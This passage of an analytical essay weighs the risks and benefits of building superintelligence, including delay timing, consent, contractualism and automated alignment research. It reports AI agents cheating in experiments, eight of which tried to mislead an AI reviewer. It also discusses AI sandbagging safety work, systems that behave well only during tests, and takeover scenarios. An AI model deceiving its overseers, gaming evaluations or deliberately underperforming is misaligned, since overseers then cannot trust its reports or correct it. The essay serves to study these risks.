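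This accounts for much of the difference between Bostrom and the economists. The benefit he counts is almost entirely extra years of life, which Growiec and Prettner leave out of their main calculations. They agree, though, that including a reduction in mortality would make the gamble more attractive.

The two analyses also treat ordinary deaths differently. The planner adds up the benefits of consumption for as long as humanity lasts. That total need not change when one person dies and another is born, so the planner counts a year's delay as the loss of a year of faster growth, while Bostrom counts it as the loss of tens of millions of lives. The same choice arose in the 20 per cent case, where counting individual deaths gave a delay of about zero and counting only extinction gave 30 years.

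AI could prevent extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but Growiec and Prettner think this benefit is small next to the danger. They estimate that humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years facing only natural risks. Nuclear and biological weapons might cut that by a factor of ten or a hundred, they say, but AI that nobody had shown to be safe would probably reduce it to decades. If they are right about the other dangers, the background risk of 0.1 per cent a year in the 20 per cent case may be too high. At 0.01 per cent, the best delay would be about 53 years.

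### Paying to reduce the risk

The discussion so far has treated the risk at any given date as fixed, with people deciding only whether and when to accept it. They could also spend money to reduce it. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think that the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

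If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the danger would arrive within twenty years, spending 5 per cent of GDP each year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1 per cent was worthwhile even when he gave no weight to future generations.

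Growiec and Prettner get much larger figures. Even with γ at 1, which makes people relatively willing to gamble, they find that humanity should give up 87.5 per cent of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. They compare the risky future with one where AI is certain to be safe and consumption still grows by 30 per cent a year, so people who gave up most of their income would soon be richer than they are today. The figure is an upper limit on what complete safety would be worth, and complete safety is not available. Jones's estimate is more useful because it allows for the possibility that spending on safety achieves little.

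If a developer can halve a 10 per cent risk through such spending, the fact that 10 per cent is below Bostrom's 97 per cent does not justify leaving the risk at 10 per cent.

### Very long lives and unknown risks

Bostrom considers lives of 1,400 years a conservative estimate, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or copy minds into computers. But he assumes that it can stop ageing and that nearly everyone will get the treatment. Suppose the chance of this is only one in ten, and that a successful launch otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years. The highest risk of everyone dying that people should accept then falls only from 97 to 77 per cent. If the chance is one in a hundred, they should still accept a 25 per cent risk.

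This is at least as good a reason to distrust the method as to support launching, because a remote chance of an enormous benefit outweighs nearly everything else. The support also weakens quickly once people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a one in ten chance of 1,400-year lives justifies a risk of only about 7 per cent. The high limits therefore hold only if people care almost as much about their lives centuries from now as about next year, or are fairly confident that superintelligence will stop ageing.

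The benefits and the danger are also linked. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the cases where it could raise living standards enormously. Something similar probably applies to medicine, because the knowledge of biology needed to rebuild an ageing body would also be enough to design a terrible disease. When weighing the two, a developer should therefore not combine the benefits of a very powerful system with the risks of a modest one.

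The estimates of risk are even less secure. Jones calls his yearly figures of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off. Yet if γ is 1, raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes his model's result from 40 years of AI to none. The speed at which safety research reduces the risk is just as uncertain, and a different speed can change Bostrom's best delay from 18 years to zero. Calculation errors can matter too. Houlden extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) to include the option of pausing. An update in August 2025 reported that the code had sometimes missed the best length of pause, and the corrected version favoured pausing in some cases.

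Growiec and Prettner collect published guesses of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and these range from zero to almost 100 per cent. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is at the bottom and Yudkowsky is near the top, while the heads of several AI companies have given figures of about 10 to 25 per cent. We have no past cases against which to check any of these numbers. Two people who agree on 20 per cent may also expect different things, since one may think that AI might never become powerful enough to take over, while the other is sure that it will but hopes that people can control it.

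A launch would be acceptable on nearly all of these guesses if the limit were 97 per cent, and unacceptable on nearly all of them, including the 0.38 per cent given by a group of forecasters with good records, if it were 0.28 per cent. With either limit, the decision depends largely on assumptions about the value of life and wealth rather than on estimates of the danger. Limits of 8, 16 or 44 per cent fall among the experts' guesses, so anyone who adopts one of these limits has to know how dangerous the AI is, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

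## Who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it

A person could choose any of these limits for herself, as Bostrom's heart patient does, and others would have little reason to complain. A frontier developer that builds a dangerous system takes the risk for about eight billion people. Many of them would set the limit much lower, and most have no say.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares the developer to a taxi driver. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström sees three differences between this driver and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release a new model. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of the release, the possible benefits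 and harms are both far larger, and Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

A 1 per cent risk of death would take nearly five months of expected life from a passenger with 40 years to live, so she should refuse the jump if it would save her only five minutes. If it offered her Bostrom's 1,400 years instead, the same risk would be well worth taking. But the driver would still have to ask her, because she is entitled to refuse even then.

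### Counting future people

Under the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that each of the roughly ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support ten billion people. On that assumption, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, which looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

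Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of the future that would be lost to extinction. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years (0.01 × 1 billion).

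The person-affecting view justifies a much shorter delay. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths among people now alive. If a year's delay means losing all 62 million lives, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months, less than a seven-millionth of the impersonal figure.

Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who held the person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. His 2026 paper mostly works out that balance. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, nevertheless calls the newer paper's focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He also objects that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying that he has yet to analyse the impersonal view. This complaint about what Bostrom chose to publish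 first is fair if policymakers are likely to read only the 2026 paper, but it doesn't show that his calculations are wrong.

Both views have uncomfortable consequences. The person-affecting view explains why a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have children. But almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore which people will be alive in 2200. On a strict version of the view, a company that buried poison due to leak in 2200 would have wronged none of its victims, since they would not have existed otherwise. The impersonal view avoids this result, but it implies that the life of a woman dying of cancer is negligible beside the lives of people who may never be born.

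It is hard to find a compromise between the interests of living people and those of future people. By Bostrom's estimates, the future could contain so many people that someone who gave each of them a billionth of the weight of a living person would still almost always put safety first. Someone who wants present lives to count for more has to limit the total weight given to future people or doubt that humanity will ever settle the stars.

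### Whether AI could inherit the future

Matthew Barnett argues that counting future lives does not support the usual case for delaying AI. Supporters of delay say that human extinction would destroy nearly all future value and that waiting gives researchers time to make it less likely. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which could end all complex life. But AI systems that killed or displaced humanity would still exist, and they might settle other star systems themselves. If they had morally relevant experiences or preferences, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their lives too.

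Only the people alive at the time, then, clearly lose from a takeover, and they also lose from delay. In Barnett's example, a ten-year pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent. About 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, would die during the pause, again assuming that AI would have saved them all. He suspects that people who would still choose the pause value the human species for its own sake, as a nationalist might value a nation above its citizens.

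Some of Barnett's critics happily admit this and see no reason to apologise for caring about human civilisation. Others reply that nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences that matter. They also point out that children share their parents' genes and much of their culture, so each generation passes on most of what it cares about, while AI might not care about any of it. Barnett answers that AI systems will learn from human writing and human trainers, and that, as far as anyone can tell, an AI civilisation could be better or worse than ours.

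But if nobody can tell, an impartial utilitarian has good reason to wait and find out. A century of research would take only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Humanity could still let AI take over afterwards, but it could not reverse a takeover. Barnett's argument for speed therefore depends on giving special weight to people alive now. He is more convincing when he says that anyone who calls an AI takeover as bad as an asteroid strike has to explain why the AI systems' lives would be worth so little.

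### Old and young, sick and healthy

People alive now also have different interests. Bostrom's timing formula gives different launch dates for people with different life expectancies. The table assumes, as before, that safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year and that everyone can expect to live 1,400 years after a successful launch.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching today is best | Best delay if launching today carries a 20% risk |
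|---|---|---|---|
| Young adult | 60 | 14% | Nearly 4 years |
| World average | 40 | 19% | 3 to 4 months |
| Person of about 80 | 10 | 50% | None |
| Seriously ill patient | 1 | 91% | None |

The formula treats a person's yearly risk of death as constant, so it probably understates how long the young should wait. A healthy person in her early twenties loses very little by waiting a decade.

Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. People in the poorest countries also have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in the richest, which gives them less reason to be patient. Their populations are younger, but this only partly offsets a life expectancy at birth that is more than 25 years lower.

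Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. In Bostrom's analysis, this view shortens the best delay, because the people whose benefits would count for more are mostly those who lose by waiting. For the young adult and the 80-year-old in the table, with a 20 per cent risk today, waiting one year adds about 9 years to the young adult's life expectancy and takes about 82 from the 80-year-old's. If everyone's years count equally, waiting is better overall only if there are more than nine such young adults for each 80-year-old. That number rises to almost nineteen if the 80-year-old's years count double.

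The result depends on who counts as worse off. One could argue that the old are better off because they have already had their share of life, and that years beyond about seventy add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and concedes that it would make the best delay significantly longer, because the young would have more to lose from a failed launch and their interests would get the extra weight.

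He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but little evidence of whether a 1,000-year-old would.

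People also care about their families. An 80-year-old might prefer a later launch for her granddaughter's sake, though Bostrom points out that the granddaughter might want an earlier one for her grandmother's sake. He thinks the two concerns roughly cancel out.

### Asking everyone

Someone can give extra weight to an old woman's interests without asking what she wants. Häggström calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also accuses AI companies of proceeding without permission from the people whose lives they risk.

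The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but a report by three of them, dated 1946, after the test had taken place, still recommended further work on the question. Nobody had asked the rest of the world to accept the risk, and nobody could have, because the wartime project was secret.

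Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on a serious difficulty with extending the remedy of informed consent, the rule doctors follow with patients, to society. If everyone affected by a project has a veto, one refusal can stop any dam, airport or new technology. Without a veto, Hansson thinks, the arrangement no longer deserves to be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

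Häggström accepts that the medical rule does not fit and asks for collective consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In 2026 he said developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

A majority of humanity would be more than four billion people, and no institution could hold the vote. Most frontier developers are American, but Americans are only about 4 per cent of humanity, so a US election could not supply the majority either. A majority also would not solve Hansson's problem, since the people who voted against would still face the risk. A vote can give a project political authority, which governments routinely rely on when they approve an airport over the objections of people under the flight path. But those people can move or vote for a government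 that will close the airport, and nobody could do either after an extinction.

### Deaths from not building

Decker gives the best-known kind of reply in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that everyone alive will die anyway without AGI, so extinction would only change when they die. People also put each other at risk every day without permission, and if that were always wrong, nobody could leave home. A driver may run over a pedestrian, and a person with flu may infect a friend.

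The reply is correct that refusing to build superintelligence has victims, and they did not agree to die of old age. But it matters who refuses. A company that decides not to build it leaves a dying man no worse off, and he has no more right to that company's work than to the work of any other laboratory that might have cured him. A government that bans superintelligence does impose something on him, because it stops willing people from helping him. It needs a justification that he could understand, as it would if it banned a promising drug.

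If everyone had a veto, the young could block the launch and the sick could block the ban, so neither policy could pass. Häggström's majority vote would at least allow a decision, provided the ballot described the deaths from waiting as well as the risk from AI.

Waiting also lets people change their minds later, while a fatal launch does not. This is a strong reason for a society to wait when opinion is divided. It is a much weaker reason for someone with a year to live, because the decision to wait is as final for her as a fatal launch would be for everyone else.

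### What people say they want

Decker and Häggström disagree about whether people would accept a risk of death in exchange for a much longer life, and neither gives any evidence. Decker believes that if everyone alive were offered a chance of immortality at some risk of death, they would take it. Häggström believes that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years, would find the offer absurd and refuse it if it carried even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse.

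Pollsters have asked some related questions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. The figure comes from polling by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and report that about 60 per cent supported the institute's call that year for a six-month pause.

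Given the 64 per cent figure, a developer probably could not claim public consent in the United States for launching a system before anyone could show that it was safe. But people who want proof of safety have not said how they would weigh an imperfect proof against the deaths that further waiting would cause. A person could agree with the statement and also, if asked, accept a 5 per cent risk to save her dying father. Polls of Americans also cannot show what people want in India or Nigeria, where incomes and life expectancy are lower and people may choose differently.

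In October 2025 the institute published a statement signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. To measure public support, a pollster would have to tell respondents the benefits, the risk, who would benefit and what would happen during a delay.

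### What each person could reject

Decker claims that anyone who argues about how much risk is too much has accepted that only consequences matter. Contractualists disagree, because they can care about the size of a risk without calculating the greatest total benefit. For the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death.

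Risk is difficult for contractualists because a person's complaint can look small beforehand and enormous afterwards. Suppose a disease will blind every child in a country, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in a million. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends an "ex ante" version of contractualism, which looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows how the risk will turn out. On this view, no child has a reasonable complaint, because the vaccine improves every child's prospects. An "ex post" version looks at how people's lives actually go. If ten million children have the vaccine, about ten will die, and each of them loses more than a blind child would, so a simple ex post view would forbid the vaccine.

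The ex ante version seems more sensible here, but it can imply, startlingly, that superintelligence should be launched immediately despite a 20 per cent risk. At that level of risk, a one-year delay takes nearly 700 years of expected life from the seriously ill patient in the table and gives the young adult about 9. If claims are measured in expected years and never added up, this one patient's claim outweighs those of all the young adults on Earth. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante approach has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging ex post instead. A contractualist could also reject expected years as the measure of claims, on the grounds that losing the only life one has is worse than missing centuries one never expected to have.

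The answer also depends on whether the benefits reach everyone. Suppose the launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a woman with 40 years left knows that she will never be able to afford the treatment. She loses four expected years and gets nothing in return. Someone who would receive the treatment gains more than 1,200 expected years, so his claim is stronger. A rule that satisfies the strongest claim would let the launch proceed despite her loss.

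A more demanding contractualist rule permits a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Under that rule, she could block the launch until the developer guaranteed her about four and a half extra years of life in return (0.9 × 44.4 = 40). That is far less than the 1,400 years Bostrom expects, so a developer that believes in benefits of this size should find the condition easy to accept, though it would still have to explain how the treatment would reach people in poor countries.

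Compensation is the usual way to treat people fairly when a risky but useful activity harms them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims are owed compensation. On that view, if a risk was fair when people took it, bad luck afterwards gives them no new claim. Compensation could still matter after an AI disaster that killed thousands, since the injured and bereaved could receive it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so developers would have to provide whatever they owed before the disaster.

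*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a person's complaint against being put at risk should be weaker when the harm is a matter of objective chance, but not when people are merely uncertain whether it will happen. Much of the risk from an AI system may be of the second kind. Developers might put the risk at 10 per cent only because they don't know whether the system already has a hidden fault that will kill everyone once it is released. If it does, then on this view the people it would kill have the same complaint as if the developers had known.

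### The Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way for people to state their own limits on risk. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined his "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 2 per cent.

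Some readers took the figure for a forecast. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but also gave about 2 per cent as the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". Häggström conflates these ideas when he describes the Faust parameter as the risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, a risk justified by the hope that AI will protect people from other dangers.

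Häggström does not specify his own limit, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. He also points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he doubts that such calculations should settle the matter when probabilities are tiny. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes reducing existential risk to a negligible level, for example below 0.001 per cent per century, which is one two-thousandth of Aaronson's figure.

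Häggström's most useful warning is that the risk accumulates over repeated releases. A developer that accepts a 2 per cent risk for one new model will presumably accept it for the next, and so will its competitors. At that risk per release, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 per cent after 10 releases and less than one half after 35.

The calculation assumes that each release brings a separate 2 per cent risk. A minor update to a model that people have used safely for a year probably brings much less, and a model much more capable than any before it could bring more. But the risks of all the releases still have to be combined. To keep the total for 35 equally risky releases at 2 per cent, each would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06 per cent. Consent also has to cover the total, because someone who agrees to take a 2 per cent risk once has not agreed to take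 it 35 times.

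## Whether dangerous systems are needed to learn how to make AI safe

A developer that takes a new risk with each release can answer that the risks will shrink, because every model teaches its researchers how to make the next one safer. The argument has three premises:

1. Some knowledge about safety can come only from highly capable systems.
2. The people who build those systems will use them to get it.
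3. The safety gained is greater than the danger added by building the systems sooner.

A virologist may need a live virus to develop a vaccine, but that doesn't justify growing more of it if she spends her time on other work or if her laboratory leaks.

### Why Anthropic wants frontier models

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic supported the first premise partly by arguing that some faults may appear only in models near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. It is useless if neither model can follow an argument. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. It expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them would produce convincing evidence of the danger.

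These reasons support building different systems. Debate needs models that can argue, and developers have had those for years. Evidence that large models are dangerous is useful mainly because someone might otherwise build them without knowing the danger. Faults that appear only near human level are the best reason to build more capable systems, but the same reasoning applies again at the next level. At some point developers have to get a system right before they have studied one like it, because some faults may appear only in superintelligence, and by the time it exists to be studied, it may be too late.

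By 2026 Anthropic had a further reason, because AI models could do safety research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up now that frontier models are helping to develop their successors, and whether the models could help to align themselves. A capable model may therefore be useful as a subject of safety research or as a researcher, and each use needs separate evidence.

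### Bostrom's burst of safety progress

Bostrom builds the first premise into a model of when to launch AGI. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and do not know what design AGI will have, so he assumes that safety improves at a moderate rate. In Phase 2, developers could deploy AGI but have not yet done so. Researchers can run the real system under restrictions, look for faults while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with their work.

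He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. By then researchers have solved the easier problems. Progress falls back to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years and then becomes very slow. The risk at launch is

p₀ × e^(−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …))

where p₀ is again the risk of launching today, each t is the time spent in one stage, and each r is the rate at which the risk falls during it.

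As an invented example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent on the day AGI becomes available. Work on the real system cuts it by 30 per cent in the first three months, to 14 per cent, and by another 30 per cent over the following year, to just under 10. After that it falls by 10 per cent a year. About 0.2 per cent of people die of ordinary causes each month throughout.

In the first three months, each month of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, about ten times the loss from ordinary deaths in that month. Over the next year, each month lowers the risk by about a third of a point, which still outweighs those deaths. After that, the reduction is less than a tenth of a point a month, too little to justify waiting, so the best pause is 15 months.

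The same burst gives people a reason to reach AGI quickly. Suppose developers could have AGI today or in five years, and that safety research lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year in the meantime. The table uses the simplest version of Bostrom's model, in which every year of life counts equally.

| AGI arrives | Burst of safety progress? | Best pause | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives the wait and the launch |
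|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Yes | 15 months | 10% | 87% |
| In five years | Yes | About 13 months | 6% | 80% |
| Today | No | 3 to 4 months | 19% | 80% |
| In five years | No | None | 12% | 78% |

Hurrying adds about seven percentage points to a person's chance of survival with the burst and about two without it. Either way, it makes the launch more dangerous, so someone who cares mainly about preventing human extinction should prefer the slower route.

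Bostrom's full model, which includes discounting and diminishing returns, often supports the same approach, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would take five years by default, but for some levels of risk the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect the burst but no measurements of it. The first months with a real AGI might instead reveal faults that nobody knows how to fix. The plan also fails if developers hurry and then cannot pause. In the example, they would launch at a risk of 20 per cent, whereas five slower years would have reduced it to 12 per cent. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors, far less than 15 months.

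Another version of his model adds safety tests. Researchers begin by treating risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent as equally likely, so the expected risk is 50 per cent. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. After one pass, the expected risk drops to about 20 per cent, and after two to about 12, even if nobody has made the system safer. The tests therefore identify very dangerous systems fairly well, but they barely distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20. They would be much less useful if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

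### The window in which AI can help but not take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In one, AI systems help researchers build more capable AI systems. In the other, safe AI systems help people make the next systems safe, measure the danger and hold development back when necessary. He wants the second loop to outpace the first or restrain it.

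This is his main reason for using AI in safety research. Suppose that safety researchers need ten more years at their present speed, and that other researchers will produce uncontrollable AI in five. If AI made the other researchers ten times as fast, they would finish in six months, and safety research would have to become more than twenty times as fast to finish first. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he says that still depending on "slow, scarce humans" for safety work at that point is a recipe for disaster, unless little of that work is needed or people can slow the other research down.

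Carlsmith thinks the best time for safety work may be a "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but could not disempower humanity if they tried. Better security widens the sweet spot, because it makes a takeover harder. The next stage is what he calls the "spicy zone", in which AI systems could take over and people depend on them not to want to.

If the window exists, the first premise justifies building systems that fall inside it. It gives much less support to building the next generation before researchers have used the current one. Bostrom's plan differs in an important way, because it pauses once AGI is available, whether or not that AGI could already take over.

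Carlsmith admits that there may be no such window, because systems able to help this much might also be able to take over. Developers might pass through it in weeks, or fail to notice that they were in it. He also lists three basic objections to relying on AI for safety work:

- People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, so they cannot train AI to produce it.
- An AI that wants power may deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well.
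- An AI capable enough to help may already be too dangerous to use.

The last of these is close to a complaint Carlsmith quotes from Connor Leahy and colleagues, that people must solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI to solve it. Part of his answer, which holds only inside the window, is that an AI system does not need perfect motives if it has no way to take over.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith's practical worries concern the second premise. AI may become good at improving AI before it becomes good at safety research, and companies may not spend enough on safety when the time comes. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race "to the brink of destruction" and brake at the last moment, partly because racing builds momentum. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but says he is speaking only for himself.

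### What automated researchers have achieved

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can do this work. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduced failures such as political bias in language models with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described the largest such experiment among these studies. Teams of five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models.

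Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw how it scored. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. A separate check rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The table gives the share of the gap the best method closed between the original model's score and a perfect score.

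| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when put under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Grants a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
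| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The leading methods also improved on the original models in tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

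For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing how they scored and the people could not. Each of the agents' winning methods was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some probably won partly by luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the tests, let AI search for promising methods and then refine what it finds.

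Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes the contrast sound starker, reporting that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and humans closed 20 per cent. However, the human figure appears to be an average over all the human ideas, while the agents' figure comes from their best methods.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 examples. The version Anthropic released had closed 72 per cent. This is encouraging for Carlsmith's second loop, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. But the unfinished model had already received some safety training, and the score covered only the same ten failures.

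These results support using AI as a researcher, but they give little reason to build more dangerous systems. Claude Opus 4.8 is a released model, and most of the models it repaired had between two and four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If existing AI can do this much, developers could do far more safety research before building anything more capable.

### Errors that nobody notices

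All ten failures have tests that a computer can score. Anthropic had already concluded from an earlier experiment that automated research was practical for problems of this kind, and that designing good tests was becoming the hard part. Some of the most important questions have no such test, including whether a system more intelligent than its examiners would behave well if it had the chance to take over.

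*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that AI could make research on such questions look more reassuring than it is, even without sabotaging it. If developers train AI systems that do research to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those the reviewers are worst at catching. Copies of the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes.

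Shared mistakes can greatly increase the chance that a set of studies misses a fatal flaw. Suppose that ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they all have the same blind spot. A developer that wrongly assumed the errors were independent would be almost certain that its system was safe. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that the overall judgement can be wrong in this way even when no single piece of evidence is wrong.

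Chen and colleagues accept this concern and give it as a reason for choosing problems where solutions are scored by a test rather than judged by a person. Even so, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that other agents might.

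People may also struggle to supervise so much work. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, a single run produces a couple of hundred batches of code and jargon, and researchers who read them often get the wrong impression.

### Problems that later AI cannot solve

Even an AI that could do alignment research perfectly would arrive too late for some problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects the view that once alignment is solved, an aligned superintelligence would deal with everything else. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They calculate that if the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

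Some dangers, such as new biological weapons designed with weaker AI, may come before aligned superintelligence. Other problems last longer, but there is only a limited time to solve them. For example, countries might agree to share power while none knows which will lead in AI, but the winner would have little reason to sign afterwards. Slow institutions also need reform in advance. And people have to decide who will have access to superintelligent advice before they can rely on it to settle anything fairly.

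A mathematical puzzle can safely be left for a better mathematician to solve later, but a power-sharing agreement may no longer be possible if people wait. Anyone who justifies the dangerous phase by the problems AI will later solve should therefore not count those that people must solve first.

### Whether the research speeds up the danger

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the safety work that people can do only when AGI is nearly finished "endgame safety". The importance of this work is a poor reason to hurry, because researchers will be able to do it whenever the endgame comes. They need a long endgame rather than an early one. Similarly, a researcher who thinks of an idea that AGI will need can keep it private. If the idea is essential, someone else will eventually publish it, and the safety work that depends on it can begin then.

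One argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime, which is why Bostrom wants to reach the final phase of AI development early. Anthropic would add that careful researchers need to be at the frontier when that phase begins. This is a reason to keep up with the leading developers but not to overtake them, unless leading is the only way to influence what the others do.

A related objection is that safety research on current systems speeds up the development of dangerous ones. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, and their commercial success attracted money for more capable models.

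Some researchers reply that faster progress now partly slows progress later. Suppose that a breakthrough brings a useful generation of models a year early but AGI only six months early, because building new chip factories and training new researchers still take time. Before AGI arrives, safety researchers then have one year less to work without those models and six months more to work with them. This helps them if a year of work with the models is worth more than two years without.

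Developing a dangerous capability a year early might help safety research, since a year with a model that can deceive people probably teaches more about deception than several years with one that cannot. But this argument fails if the breakthrough attracts so much money that AGI also arrives a full year early. It also weakens as AGI approaches, because less time remains for progress to slow. Some people who accept the argument think that faster progress had stopped being beneficial by about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3.

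### Safeguards that let AI climb higher

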